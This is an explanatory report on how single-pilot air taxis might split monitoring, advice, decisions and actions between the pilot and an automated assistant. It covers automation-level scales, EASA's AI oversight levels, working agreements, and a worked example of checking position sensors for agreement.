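# Pilot and automated assistant in urban air mobility: who monitors, who advises and who decides

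## Air taxis, their pilots and the automated assistant

Urban air mobility means short flights that carry passengers or cargo within and around cities, mostly in small electric aircraft. *Assuring Increasingly Autonomous Systems in Human-Machine Teams* (Bhattacharyya, Davis and colleagues, 2021) describes the aim as flexible, short-distance air travel for a mass public. This would require quiet, efficient aircraft and, as *Assured Autonomy* (2020) points out, a way to manage large numbers of them over a small area. The trade press often uses a broader term, "advanced air mobility", which covers almost any novel aircraft, including small cargo drones.

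Most air taxis are eVTOLs, electric aircraft that take off and land vertically. Some have only rotors and resemble a large drone with a cabin. Others also have wings. They rise on their rotors, gather speed until the wings carry the weight, and then fly like an airplane. Changing between the two kinds of flight, called transition, is the hard part. American regulators put the winged kind in a category called powered lift, which Halldale's *eVTOL Training* (2026) describes as aircraft that can hover like a helicopter but cruise like an airplane.

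Air taxi designs that put a pilot on board have only one. Software does part of what a second pilot would do by monitoring the sensors, giving warnings, suggesting actions and, in some designs, taking action. Papers funded by NASA call such software an "increasingly autonomous system", meaning one with more autonomous functions than systems in use today. This report calls it the "assistant". How to divide the work and the decisions between the pilot and the assistant is still an open design question.

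### A computer between the pilot and the rotors

In a traditional light airplane or helicopter, rods and cables connect the pilot's controls to the moving surfaces or the rotor blades. An eVTOL has an indirect flight control system instead. When the pilot moves the stick, it sends an electrical signal to a computer. The computer treats the signal as a request for a certain motion, calculates the thrust from each rotor and the angle of each surface needed to produce it, and sends those commands to the motors. It then compares the measured motion with the requested motion and corrects the difference. All currently proposed eVTOL designs work this way, according to *Enabling Novel Collaborative Control Paradigms between Humans and Machines* (Neogi, Graydon and colleagues, 2025), a review written mostly by NASA researchers.

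A pilot describes one version in The Air Current after trying it in simulators for the F-35 fighter and for an air taxi made by the Californian company Joby. The aircraft's speed over the ground is proportional to how far the pilot pushes the stick. A small push to the right gives a slow drift to the right, and a bigger push gives a faster one. When the pilot centres the stick, the computer brings the speed back to zero and holds a hover. In a conventional helicopter, centring the stick does not stop a drift. The pilot has to tilt the helicopter the other way to stop it, then level out at the right moment.

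These aircraft could hardly fly without a computer. Many steer at low speed by varying the thrust of individual rotors. The passenger aircraft of the Chinese company EHang has sixteen rotors, and no pilot could set the thrust of each by hand several times a second. In a winged design, the correct mix of rotor and wing also changes continuously during the transition between hovering and forward flight, and the aircraft responds sluggishly near the hover, where it needs to be precise. Neogi and colleagues add that some manoeuvres, such as a crosswind landing on an elevated pad, may be impossible to fly without new displays and automation.

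An air taxi pilot cannot bypass the computer that controls the rotors. If that system suffers a catastrophic fault in an eight-rotor aircraft, Neogi and colleagues write, it is unclear what the pilot could do to recover, if anything. When people say the pilot has the final say in an air taxi, they mean over where the aircraft goes and what it attempts, since the computer controls each rotor.

### One pilot where an airliner has two

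On an airliner, one pilot flies while the other monitors. The monitoring pilot reads the instruments, runs the checklists, handles the radio and speaks up when the flight departs from the plan. If one misreads an altitude or forgets a step, the other has a fair chance of catching it. An air taxi pilot has no monitoring pilot, and flies low over a dense city with less room between aircraft than is usual today. Looking down and sorting out a confusing screen takes roughly ten seconds, in which an aircraft at 60 knots covers about 300 metres.

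According to Neogi and colleagues, a lone pilot with advanced automation may have advantages over one without it. But there is still no second pilot, so the habits that airlines have built around having two are missing as well.

Those habits are called crew resource management, the trained practice of sharing information, cross-checking each other and settling decisions as a crew. Bhattacharyya and colleagues credit the training with making aviation safer. It helps partly by making monitoring compulsory. Without a rule requiring checks, pilots under time pressure skip them before they put off flying tasks. Putting off a flying task immediately takes the aircraft off its intended path, while skipping a check usually has no consequences because on most flights there is nothing to find.

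A simulation led by Amy Pritchett at Pennsylvania State University, summarised by Neogi and colleagues, showed the same mechanism. It modelled a day of drone deliveries in which five electric vehicles made 60 flights over 30 missions. One vehicle had a degraded battery and, if nobody noticed, would eventually set off without enough energy to finish its flight. The researchers varied what information each human or machine team member had and when the monitoring took place. No arrangement detected the bad battery perfectly. Monitoring added work for whoever did it, and as workload rose, checks were delayed until they were too late to help. The simulation covered only small delivery drones, so it gives no figure for a pilot carrying passengers. It does suggest that adding a human or automated monitor is not enough if the monitor lacks the right information at the right time.

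Crews also improvise. A 2013 report for the American regulator, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), examined major incidents in which pilots had prevented a possible catastrophe. Neogi and colleagues report that malfunctioning equipment was a threat in 55% of those incidents, and that in more than 45% of these malfunction cases, no checklist or procedure existed for the problem. Because the sample includes only successes, it cannot show how often pilots fail in similar situations. But it is a fair reason for caution about removing pilots, since some of what they contribute is not in any manual.

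### Two crew rules in software

Designers have copied some of this, though they cannot copy all of it. Bhattacharyya and colleagues, from the avionics company Collins Aerospace and two universities, built a software copilot and gave it two rules from crew resource management.

The first rule is to wait for an acknowledgement. In human crews, a colleague counts as informed only once they confirm what they were told. In the software, the pilot has to reply to a warning about a faulty sensor, and can agree or disagree with it. The second rule is that the captain listens to everyone else and then decides, so the assistant presents what it has found and the pilot makes the decision. From these rules the team could work out that the cockpit display must show the pilot the information about the sensor and let the pilot say whether the aircraft should go on using it.

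Both rules lose some of their value when applied to an automated assistant. An acknowledgement proves that the pilot responded, but not that the pilot understood. A human copilot who hears a distracted "yeah, okay" can ask again, while software that receives a button press has less evidence of whether the pilot understood. A captain who hears everyone out normally hears from people who can notice things nobody told them to look for, which this rule-based assistant cannot do.

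### Who may decide and who must answer

The captain in the second rule is formally called the pilot in command, the person who has final authority over a flight and is responsible for its safety. In an air taxi with one pilot on board, that pilot has this role. How the role applies to a flight with no pilot on board is a separate legal question.

Human-autonomy teaming means designing a person and an automated system to work as interdependent members of one team. The system is a teammate rather than a tool if it does its part with some independence and if it and the person each depend on the other's work to reach their shared goal. Neogi and colleagues observe that current safety rules still treat the aircraft as a tool in the hands of pilots who are responsible for it. They also warn that findings about human crews will not transfer directly to mixed teams.

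By definition, the pilot in command has both decision authority, which is the power to decide what will be done, and responsibility, which is having to answer for the outcome. Automation separates the two. In an ordinary climb on autopilot, the pilot selects 3,000 feet, and the autopilot then moves the controls and levels the aircraft off without further input from the pilot. If it fails to level off and the aircraft climbs into the path of another, the pilot has to answer for it. The pilot therefore no longer flies the climb but still has to check it, watching the altimeter all the way up and staying ready to take over.

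Neogi and colleagues call this an authority-responsibility mismatch, which causes the extra checking. Their eVTOL example is an automated hover mode, which engineers proposed because the aircraft can be difficult to control when slowing from winged flight to vertical flight. The mode might switch on automatically below a certain speed, control how quickly the aircraft slows down, or bring it to a hover over a chosen point. Although the mode is meant to reduce the pilot's work, some versions could add to it by requiring frequent looks at the displays. They could also leave the pilot less aware of what the aircraft is doing and less able to step in.

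Neogi and colleagues take a 1951 report by the psychologist Paul Fitts to mean that people are poor *passive* monitors, which leaves open that they could monitor well when the task keeps them involved. The report is usually cited as evidence that people are bad at monitoring in general. If the narrower reading is right, how well a pilot monitors depends partly on how the task is designed.

### Alerts, recommendations and automatic actions

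Suppose an air taxi's battery is draining faster than planned. An alert only informs the pilot of the problem, with a tone and a message. A recommendation also proposes a response, such as diverting to a landing pad four minutes away, and may include the reasons for choosing that pad. With an automatic action, the software turns the aircraft toward the pad.

Alerts, recommendations and automatic actions differ in what happens if the pilot does nothing. After an alert or a recommendation, the aircraft stays on its course while the battery drains. After an automatic action, it is already heading for the landing pad, and a pilot who disagrees has to notice and stop it. In intermediate arrangements, the software acts once the pilot consents, or after a delay unless the pilot objects.

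A recommendation leaves the decision with the pilot but favors one option, because a busy pilot has to look for the others. When the assistant acts automatically, the concern is whether the pilot can foresee the action and undo it. The American rule on cockpit equipment for large airplanes already requires equipment to behave in a "predictable and unambiguous" way and to let the crew intervene as appropriate to the task. Other classes of aircraft have similar rules.

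### The industry in December 2026

By the start of December 2026, no eVTOL had an FAA type certificate, the design approval required for routine commercial service, and nobody in the United States had bought a ticket to ride in one. AIN's *The year in eVTOLs* (2026) traces how the expected start of service slipped. Uber's air taxi division first expected service in 2023. Joby, which bought that division, aimed for 2024, and manufacturers then moved their targets to 2025 and 2026. The two best-known American developers, Joby and Archer, now aim for 2027.

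Joby flew its first piloted transition in April 2025 and expects FAA pilots to start learning to fly the aircraft by the middle of 2027. The flight tests that count toward certification come after that, and *Joby and Archer Push eVTOL Passenger Flights to 2027* (AIN, 2026) reports the company's estimate that they typically take six to 18 months. Joby hopes to carry paying passengers before those tests end, under an FAA trial scheme called the eVTOL Integration Pilot Program. As of November, Archer's aircraft, Midnight, had not made a piloted transition. That month Archer received a market survey certificate, an experimental approval for showing an aircraft to prospective customers, but it covers only conventional runway operations (Ryan, 2026, *Joby, Archer Push Initial Passenger Operations to 2027*). A third American maker, Beta, had obtained the first such certificate for an eVTOL in October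 (Comoglio, 2026, *FAA Grants First eVTOL Market Survey Certificate to BETA Technologies*).

Companies have still done plenty of flying. The FAA scheme pairs state and local governments with manufacturers and operators to fly real missions before certification. Its eight projects span 28 states. Beta flew the first mission in July, when two of its electric airplanes relayed a genetically modified pig heart from Virginia to Baltimore. Those airplanes use runways, so they are not eVTOLs. Joby has flown its air taxi in demonstrations in Texas and Florida.

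Joby, Archer and Beta all plan to have a pilot on board. Joby's head of operations told Halldale that for several years the company will use pilots with thousands of hours of flight time. The FAA has issued a training rule that allows instruction in aircraft with only one set of controls, according to Military & Aerospace Electronics' *FAA issues final rule for pilot training and certification of powered-lift aircraft*.

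Other makers plan to fly without a pilot on board. Wisk, an American company, is testing its autonomous Generation 6 air taxi at a purpose-built site in Hollister, California (Comoglio, 2026, *Wisk Aero Opens eVTOL Vertiport at Hollister Airport*). EHang is much further along. By its own count, it has completed more than 5,000 pilotless passenger flights in the Chinese city of Hefei (闫, 2026, *Anhui looks to commercialize passenger eVTOL*), and its aircraft and operation hold the type, production, airworthiness and operating certificates that China requires. But in late August it still lacked final approval to sell tickets to the public. EHang says regulators turned cautious after a serious accident in June involving a piloted light sport aircraft (吴, 2026, *商业化审批延后，亿航智能撤回全年营收指引*). Aviation Week's *EHang Exports Sandbox Model To Vietnam Amid China Delay* calls the delay indefinite.

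The two camps overlap. Joby is building an air taxi for a pilot, but it has also flown an autonomous Cessna Caravan from coast to coast. An operator on the ground monitored the flights, and a safety pilot was on board. The company told AIN that the safety pilot made no control inputs during the eastbound crossing.

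## Dividing monitoring, advice, decision and action

Suppose an air taxi is crossing a city at 100 knots while a heavy rain shower drifts over its route 6 kilometres ahead, about two minutes away. The aircraft can pass to the north, which makes the flight slightly longer, but it has to start turning within the next minute.

When there is rain ahead, someone or something has to notice it, suggest a way round it, decide whether to follow the suggestion, and turn the aircraft. A pilot alone in a simple aircraft does all four and may never think of them as separate. Designers separate them because software can take over some and leave the rest. Researchers divide them slightly differently. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) bases its guidance on artificial intelligence on a four-part model: acquiring information, analysing it, deciding and acting. In that model, noticing the rain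 covers the acquiring and much of the analysing, and advice is help with deciding.

### Five ways to share one turn

If the assistant only informs, it sounds a tone and shows the rain on the map. The pilot has to judge how bad the rain is, find a way around it, check that route for buildings and other aircraft, and steer. The pilot has to do all of this within the minute, along with whatever they were already doing.

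An assistant that recommends also proposes passing to the north. The pilot no longer has to search for a route, but still has to judge the proposal and fly it. If the assistant gives no reasons, judging the proposal properly can take nearly as long as finding a route unaided.

With action by consent, the assistant prepares the turn and waits for the pilot to press a button, which is the pilot's only physical task. The pilot has to check the turn before pressing, but after approving many such turns around showers, the pilot may well press without checking first.

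When the assistant acts unless vetoed, the pilot's silence counts as approval instead of refusal. For example, a message announces that the aircraft will turn north in 20 seconds, and the aircraft turns unless the pilot cancels. A pilot with nothing else to do will find this about as easy as giving consent, but one who spends those 20 seconds talking to an air traffic controller will have approved the turn without knowing about it. The designer must therefore make the countdown long enough for the pilot to look and think, but short enough that the turn can still avoid the rain.

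An assistant that acts before reporting turns the aircraft and then displays a message. This takes none of the pilot's time before the turn, but the pilot may then need a fair amount of time to find out what changed, check whether the new path is clear and decide whether to undo the turn. Meanwhile, the aircraft flies another half a kilometre along the new path every ten seconds.

The shower leaves about a minute for a decision, but some emergencies leave far less. *The Necessity of a Human Pilot in eVTOL* (2026), a study from the Chinese manufacturer Aerofugia, cites helicopter research in which pilots had roughly 1.0 to 1.5 seconds to reduce the pitch of the rotor blades after losing power. That is too short for a consent button or a countdown, so either the pilot or the software has to act immediately.

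### What the older scales rank

The engineer Thomas Sheridan described the best-known scale of automation in 1992. Its ten levels range from a human who makes all the decisions to a computer that decides and acts on its own. In *Autonomous, Context-Sensitive, Task Management Systems and Decision Support Tools I*, Mosier, Fischer and colleagues (2017) present it alongside an alternative ten-level scale that Mica Endsley and David Kaber published in 1999.

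Sheridan's middle levels closely match the arrangements above. At level 5 the computer carries out its suggestion if the human approves, at level 6 it does so unless the human vetoes in time, and at level 7 it acts and then informs the human. Levels 2 to 4 cover recommending, with the computer offering all the options at level 2, some of them at level 3 and one at level 4. Informing has no level of its own, so an aircraft with excellent rain warnings and one with none could both be at level 1, as long as the pilot makes every decision.

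Endsley and Kaber divided the lower levels more finely, according to whether the human, the computer or both generate the options. Their level 7, a "rigid system" in which the human must choose from the computer's list, resembles Sheridan's level 3. Describing an aircraft as having "level 7 automation" is therefore ambiguous without the name of the scale.

They also ran an experiment in which people watched moving targets on a screen, worked out possible responses, chose one and carried it out, with a computer helping at different levels. Participants performed best when they assessed the situation and thought up the responses themselves, and the computer only carried out the response. Computer guidance on which option to choose made their decisions worse or led them to second-guess themselves. Researchers often cite this as evidence for keeping automation low. Mosier and colleagues point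 out that the experiment never varied how much the computer helped with gathering and interpreting information, so it provides little evidence about an assistant that mainly informs.

Christopher Wickens and colleagues later combined the level of help and the stage of work at which it comes into the "degree of automation". It is low for a plain warning and high for software that acts without consent. A higher degree usually means less work for the pilot and a faster response. But the pilot also tends to know less about what is going on, and the consequences are worse when the software is wrong, especially the first time the pilot sees it fail.

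An icing experiment by Nadine Sarter and Beth Schroeder, which Mosier and colleagues also describe, bears most directly on the choice between informing and recommending. Pilots flew a simulator into icing conditions with a display that either showed where ice was building up or told them what to do about it. Both kinds of display helped when they were correct, but when they were wrong, pilots given instructions did worse than those shown only where the ice was. A pilot can compare rain on a map with the view outside, but has much less to check when told only to "turn north". This is a good reason to show the evidence with any recommendation, though a lone pilot with one minute left may not have time to study it.

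### Europe's levels of human oversight

EASA classifies AI systems by how much authority and oversight the human keeps. Its newest official summary, a paper for a September 2026 conference, lists four levels (EASA, 2026). At Level 0, AI gathers and analyses information in the background, with no direct user and no link to a decision. At Level 1, it assists a person. At Level 2, it can decide and act automatically under human oversight. At Level 3, it operates with little or no human intervention in real time.

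EASA is still working out the details. Its guidance of March 2024 covers Levels 1 and 2. In June 2026 it proposed a new issue that adds guidance for Level 3, where the human may be elsewhere or absent, and took comments until 12 August (EASA, 2026). A separate EASA proposal from November 2025 would introduce detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in aviation.

EASA's 2024 guidance defines authority as the ability to make a decision without the other team member's approval. It describes three levels of software, each split in two. Level 1A software improves the information a person receives, and Level 1B software helps the person choose. At Level 2A the software can act, but EASA counts the pilot's authority as full because the pilot can cross-check every decision and intervene in every action. At Level 2B the software takes some decisions fairly independently, and the pilot can still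 intervene in its actions but has only partial authority. At Level 3A a person can override the software only after an alert, when safety or security requires it, and at Level 3B nobody is there to override it.

EASA does not place the five arrangements on its own scale, but its definitions suggest roughly where they belong.

| Arrangement | If the pilot does nothing | Sheridan's level | Likely EASA level |
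|---|---|---|---|
| Informs | Flies into the rain | None of its own | 1A |
| Recommends | Flies into the rain | 2 to 4 | 1B |
| Acts by consent | Flies into the rain | 5 | Usually 2A |
| Acts unless vetoed | Turns after the countdown | 6 | 2A or 2B |
| Acts and then reports | Has already turned | 7 | 2A, 2B or 3A |

The last two rows are vague because EASA's levels depend on what the pilot can follow and overrule, regardless of what the software does by default. In one of EASA's examples, a system decides by itself to continue an automatic landing, but it can still be Level 2A because the pilot monitors it and can break off the landing. The same software would be classified at a higher level if nobody monitored it closely.

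An EASA level also stays fixed for the life of the design and reflects the most independent action the system can take. An assistant that normally only makes recommendations but can turn the aircraft by itself in one rare situation is classified by its ability to make that turn. The 2024 classification applies only to systems that contain machine learning, so it would exclude a purely rule-based assistant like the basic version of the Collins software copilot. The proposed issue extends the guidance to symbolic AI, which works from explicit logic and knowledge, and may cover some rule-based assistants.

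None of these levels guarantees that the pilot can oversee the automation. EASA's conference paper concedes that putting a human "in the loop" is not enough, and suggests that regulators ask whether the human can realistically perform the expected role when things go wrong.

### Why handing over a task creates another one

The authority-responsibility mismatch leaves the pilot answerable for work that the software does. Amy Pritchett of Penn State said at a 2026 conference that a human can delegate authority to a machine and take it back, but cannot delegate responsibility for a safe outcome (Aerospace America, *Professor Amy Pritchett Calls for Team Autonomy to Safeguard Global Airspace*, 2026). If so, better design cannot remove the mismatch, because it arises whenever software does anything that matters to safety while the law holds the pilot responsible.

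In the shower example, a pilot who makes the turn by hand already knows why the aircraft is turning, how far it will go and what lies to the north. When the assistant makes the turn, the pilot has to get each of those facts from a display or a message.

Even an assistant that only informs creates some monitoring work for the pilot. Once the assistant is responsible for detecting rain, the pilot takes the absence of an alert to mean that the weather ahead is clear. To be certain of this, the pilot would have to keep looking for rain too, which is the task the assistant was supposed to take over.

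Pritchett's main criticism is that most automation cannot detect when it is reaching its limits and signal that it needs help, so the supervisor has to wait for something to go wrong and then intervene in time. If an assistant reliably signalled when it was uncertain, the pilot could save most of the checking for those moments. That reliability is hard to guarantee, because an assistant that misreads the radar with high confidence will not alert the pilot.

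### A delivery fleet with one bad battery

Pritchett's group built this mismatch into its simulation of a drone delivery business, in which one of the five vehicles had a degraded battery. Neogi and colleagues write that the business delivered cookies and that its remote operators could not see the vehicles.

The researchers modelled the actions the work required, including their timing and the information each needed. They then varied who had the authority to do each action and who was responsible for its result. When one team member had the authority and another was responsible, the simulation could generate a monitoring action while it ran.

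The group compared basic, full and extended monitoring by the work and information each required, how often each could catch the bad battery, and how often each would raise a false alarm. Neogi and colleagues do not say how the three forms differed or give their detection rates, so readers cannot tell from their account which is best. They say more about why none of the three was perfect.

The data are spread around the team. A remote operator cannot judge a battery if only the vehicle has the readings, and sending them adds to everyone's work. A check made too early may miss a problem that is not yet visible. Team members also need to be able to interrupt each other for urgent jobs, and an interruption can delay a check.

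A monitor needs a standard to compare the battery with. This can be the operational goal, which is having enough energy for the next flight, or an idealised model of how the process should go. A worn battery could fall short of the ideal and still have enough energy for a short delivery. A monitor using the ideal would then raise an alarm that the business did not need, while one using the goal might not raise one until a longer flight was planned.

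Boredom and inattention do not appear among these obstacles. A tireless machine given the job of monitoring would meet them as well.

### Are people bad at monitoring?

"Human operators are poor monitors," Pritchett said at the same conference, citing the 1951 Fitts report. Neogi and colleagues read that report's finding as applying only to passive monitors.

Henneman, Frick and colleagues (1951) wrote *Human Engineering for an Effective Air-Navigation and Traffic-Control System*, which Fitts edited. The report is famous mainly for a list of 11 statements about what people do better than machines and vice versa. De Winter and Dodou (2011) note in *Why the Fitts list has persisted throughout the history of function allocation* that researchers were still citing the list 60 years later. Mosier and colleagues criticise it as static and centred on the machine. Neogi and colleagues object that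 such lists treat human abilities as fixed, whatever the design, and offer no theory of why people do a task well or badly.

The two sides disagree less about monitoring than they appear to. Both would probably agree that a pilot who watches a screen for an hour with nothing to do will miss things. Pritchett, describing passive monitoring, said it is hard "to just sit and stare at this thing".

The wording still matters for design, because if people monitor badly in all circumstances, designers should give as much of the monitoring as possible to software, even though the pilot remains responsible for what it misses. The narrower reading, which favours giving the pilot an active part, fits the evidence somewhat better. In Endsley and Kaber's experiment, people did best when they worked out the responses themselves, and in the icing experiment, pilots coped better with wrong information when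 they had to interpret it. Neither experiment tested how well pilots stay watchful over a long, dull flight, so the question is still open.

Pritchett's own proposals would also keep pilots active, by giving software the dull jobs, such as routine radio calls and wide system checks, and leaving pilots more of the flying. For the shower, that favours having the assistant recommend a turn or ask for consent, rather than make the turn and tell the pilot afterwards. This takes more of the pilot's time, and a lone pilot near a busy landing pad may have none to spare.

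### When the division changes during the flight

Each of the five arrangements settles one decision between one pilot and one assistant. Real designs can be messier. A team under Nancy Leveson at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) listed nine patterns, which it calls dynamics, that appear when several people or machines control something together. Neogi and colleagues give their names, which mean roughly the following:

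- cognitive alignment: the partners have compatible pictures of the situation, so the pilot and the assistant agree where the rain is
- lateral coordination: partners at the same rank fit their actions together, as when two air taxis settle which goes first
- mutually closing control loops: one partner supplies feedback or action that another needs to keep control
- shared authority: more than one partner can command the same thing
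- transfer of authority: one partner hands control to another
- dynamic authority: who may decide what changes during the operation
- dynamic hierarchy: who ranks above whom changes
- dynamic membership: partners join or leave the team
- dynamic connectivity: the links between partners appear, break or move

The researchers then used these patterns, and seven features of how a team is built, to examine 101 interactions between components of aerospace systems, some in service and others prototypes or concepts. They found evidence of designs with each of the nine patterns, and systems not yet in service tended to have more of the patterns.

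The researchers warn that the sample may not represent aerospace systems in general, because they found most of the systems while reading the literature on teaming. People who write about teaming have a reason to pick elaborate examples, and a concept that exists only on paper can include any number of interactions. The trend toward complexity may therefore be weaker than it appears in the sample. The list is still useful as a set of things that can go wrong, and the MIT team has built a hazard analysis method on it.

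If the assistant's authority changes during a flight, the pilot has one more thing to keep track of. For example, the assistant might wait for the pilot's consent in cruise but act near the ground unless the pilot vetoes it. A pilot who confuses the two may wait for the assistant to turn while the assistant waits for consent.

### Agreements made before takeoff

One remedy is to settle such questions before the flight. *Crew Resource Management for Automated Teammates (CRM-A)*, by Shively, Lachter and colleagues, describes "working agreements", which set out the goals, procedures and division of responsibility for a particular situation. People write them when there is time to think, and the team can put them into effect quickly when the situation arises. They help a pilot and an assistant work together, much as standard operating procedures help two airline pilots who have never met.

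The division can depend on conditions. In one example from Shively and colleagues, the automation follows a route on its own authority until it detects a possible hazard, then asks the human whether to continue. An agreement can also set a threshold for suggesting changes, so that the assistant does not propose a new route every time the wind shifts a little. It can also let the assistant make small deviations without asking. In the shower example, a pilot might agree before takeoff that the assistant may fly around rain if the detour is short and stays inside a certain corridor, but must ask about anything larger.

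The Aerofugia study gives a similar scheme, with example thresholds, for an aircraft that drifts off its route. The automation generally handles a deviation of less than 50 metres that lasts less than 10 seconds. Between 50 and 200 metres, or 10 and 30 seconds, the pilot may need to monitor and perhaps intervene. Beyond 200 metres or 30 seconds, a human typically has to get involved promptly. A drawback is that the pilot gets the problem after it has grown, and possibly after half a minute of paying attention to something else.

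Shively and colleagues suggest that the pilot and the assistant review their agreements in a briefing, perhaps through a special display, and brief again when the plan changes. For actions during the flight, they borrow an airline practice called "verbalize, verify, monitor". One crew member says what they are about to do, the other confirms that it fits the plan, and both watch the result. An assistant that announced "turning north for rain" and waited for a reply would be following the first two steps, but the pilot would still have to monitor the turn.

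Workload could be one of the conditions that shift a task from the pilot to the assistant. This is difficult because the assistant would have to detect that the pilot is overloaded and then tell the pilot that it has taken over a task, which gives the pilot another message to process. Shively and colleagues suggest that the pilot could instead trigger the change by voice or with a button, which lets the pilot choose the moment and know who is doing what. They leave the choice between the two methods to further research.

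They expect the pilot to remain the team's leader for the foreseeable future, with exceptions. If a pilot is incapacitated, or leaves the flight plan with no plausible explanation, an agreement might authorise the automation to contact air traffic control or, in an extreme case, take over the aircraft.

An agreement can only cover situations that somebody anticipated. It probably would not have covered many of the malfunctions that pilots have handled without a checklist. It therefore also needs a default for when none of its conditions apply, and the pilot needs to know that default.

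## When a position sensor fails

In the first of their two cases, Bhattacharyya and colleagues consider a small decision about whether an air taxi should keep using a position sensor that may be faulty. As the aircraft flies between tall buildings, its GPS position drifts from its true position. The assistant detects this before the pilot does, warns the pilot and proposes another sensor. The pilot then agrees or disagrees.

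The pilot can give only a few answers, so it is easy to follow what the software does with each one and what it does when the pilot gives none.

### Three sources of position

The aircraft has three position sensors: GPS, lidar and an inertial measurement unit.

A GPS receiver measures how long radio signals take to arrive from satellites. The signals travel at the speed of light, so each delay gives a distance, and the distances to four or more satellites fix the receiver's position. *GNSS Anomaly Detection in Urban Canyons* (2026), a survey of satellite positioning in cities, ranks two effects of tall buildings as the dominant problems. The receiver may pick up the direct signal mixed with echoes from nearby walls, or a building may block the direct signal so that only an echo gets through. An echo travels further than the direct signal, so if its detour adds 100 metres, the receiver places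 that satellite 100 metres too far away and calculates the wrong position.

The survey covers ways to catch a bad signal before it affects the calculated position. The assistant in this case checks later, by comparing the calculated GPS position with the other two, but a real aircraft could do both.

Lidar sends out laser pulses and times their reflections, which gives the distance to each surface around the aircraft. Software turns those distances into a position by matching them to a stored map. Buildings provide many surfaces to match, so lidar tends to work well in places where GPS works badly. It can still go wrong if the map is out of date, fog scatters the light, or two stretches of street look alike.

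The inertial measurement unit senses acceleration and rotation. Starting from a known position, a computer adds up the accelerations to get speed, then the speeds to get distance travelled. Buildings cannot block these measurements, but small errors also add up, so the calculated position drifts until another sensor corrects it.

The case itself includes very little of this physics. Bhattacharyya and colleagues ran it in the X-Plane flight simulator with a model of the AW609, an aircraft with tilting rotors, and used a test screen to add an error to the GPS reading. They assumed the lidar and inertial positions were sound.

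### The warning and the reply

The exchange between the assistant and the pilot has five steps:

1. The assistant compares the three positions. Lidar and the inertial unit roughly agree, and GPS is a long way from both.
2. It works out the aircraft's position from lidar and the inertial unit, leaving out GPS.
3. It warns the pilot that GPS is unreliable and gives the position it has worked out. It also identifies the active sensor, which the aircraft is using now, and the recommended sensor, which it proposes to use next.
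4. The pilot agrees or disagrees that GPS is unreliable.
5. If the pilot agrees and the assistant has a reliable sensor to offer, the aircraft changes to it. Otherwise it stays with GPS.

This is action by consent. While the active sensor is reliable, the assistant recommends keeping it, so it does not keep asking the pilot to switch sensors for a slightly better reading.

### The agreement test

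The assistant has no independent knowledge of where the aircraft is, so it judges each sensor by the others. A sensor counts as reliable if its position is within a horizontal limit and a vertical limit of the position from at least one other sensor. Both limits depend on the aircraft's height above the ground, *a*. In symbols, sensor *i* is reliable if there is another sensor *j* for which

horizontal distance (*i*, *j*) ≤ *H*(*a*) and vertical distance (*i*, *j*) ≤ *V*(*a*).

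Bhattacharyya and colleagues give no figures for the limits. Tighter limits near the ground would make sense, since an error of 30 metres matters little in open sky but could put a landing aircraft beside its pad. But two sensors whose readings differ by 20 metres might then pass the test in cruise and fail it on the approach, although neither had become less accurate. The pilot would get the warning at one of the busiest moments of the flight.

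In this example of the test, positions are distances to the right of the centre of the aircraft's route. The aircraft is actually 8 metres to the right. The example ignores height, and the horizontal limit is 30 metres.

| Sensor | Position on the line | Distance to nearest other sensor | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPS | 120 m | 108 m | Unreliable |
| Lidar | 5 m | 7 m | Reliable |
| Inertial unit | 12 m | 7 m | Reliable |

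The test gives the right result here. An autopilot that followed the GPS reading would steer 120 metres to the left to get back to the centre of the route. The aircraft would end up 112 metres to the left of the centre, where in a city it could hit a building.

A sensor can never be the only one to pass the test. It passes only if its reading is close to another sensor's, in which case the other sensor passes too. For example, if the lidar and inertial unit readings are within 30 metres of each other, both sensors pass. The number of sensors judged reliable can therefore be zero, two or three. Bhattacharyya and colleagues proved for each sensor in their model that it cannot be the only reliable one. The argument requires both comparisons to use the same limit. If the assistant set each sensor's limit from that sensor's own height reading, one of a pair could pass while the other failed.

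This means that all three sensors can fail the check when only one is right. Suppose GPS reads 120 metres and lidar a correct 5 metres, as before, but the inertial unit has drifted to 60 metres. Each reading is now more than 30 metres from the other two, so all three sensors fail, including the lidar. The assistant has nothing to recommend, and the aircraft stays with GPS even if the pilot agrees that GPS is wrong.

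The test can also be too loose. If the three readings were 0, 25 and 50 metres, all three sensors would pass, because the middle reading is within 30 metres of both others. But the outer two are 50 metres apart, so at least one of them must be off by 25 metres or more.

### When two sensors are wrong together

In another case, GPS, lidar and the inertial unit give the same readings as in the table (120, 5 and 12 metres), but the aircraft really is 120 metres to the right of its route. GPS is correct, and the other two are wrong by more than 100 metres.

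The test gives the same result as before because its only inputs, the readings and the limit, have not changed. It rejects the good sensor and passes both bad ones. The assistant then tells the pilot that GPS is unreliable, gives a position more than 100 metres from the true one, and recommends changing to a sensor that is wrong.

Two sensors that work in different ways will rarely be wrong by nearly the same amount at the same time, unless something links them. An inertial position needs regular correction from another sensor, and in a street where GPS is poor, that sensor might well be lidar. If the lidar software then matched the aircraft's surroundings to the wrong stretch of street, the correction would introduce the same error into the inertial position, and the two positions would agree even though both were wrong.

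Suppose, for illustration, that lidar and the inertial unit each give a badly wrong position on one flight in 1,000. If the failures are independent, both will be wrong on one flight in a million, and their errors would also have to be nearly equal for the assistant to reject a good GPS reading. If a shared cause makes both sensors badly wrong on one flight in 10,000, the assistant will do so at least 100 times as often as it would if the failures were independent.

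Ganeriwala, Jones and colleagues (2025), three of whom co-wrote the earlier paper, extend the case in *Design and Validation of Learning Aware HMI For Learning-Enabled Increasingly Autonomous Systems*. They acknowledge that the scenario assumes lidar and the inertial unit are more reliable than GPS, and that either can also be in error. They represent each error as a difference between two positions and leave out how the sensors work inside, so their model cannot be used to estimate how often two sensors might fail together.

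### What the pilot's answer settles

In the 2021 paper, the active sensor changes only if the assistant had a sensor to recommend at the previous step and the pilot agrees that the active sensor is unreliable. The recommended sensor then becomes the active one.

The assistant can warn and recommend repeatedly, but it cannot change the sensor without the pilot's agreement, so the pilot's authority is well protected. Bhattacharyya and colleagues proved that, in their model, the assistant does not change the sensor when the pilot disagrees.

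They also proved a more elaborate property. If the active sensor is unreliable, at least one of these must be true:

- the pilot disagreed with the assistant's assessment
- the sensor became unreliable only at this step
- no reliable sensor was available at the previous step

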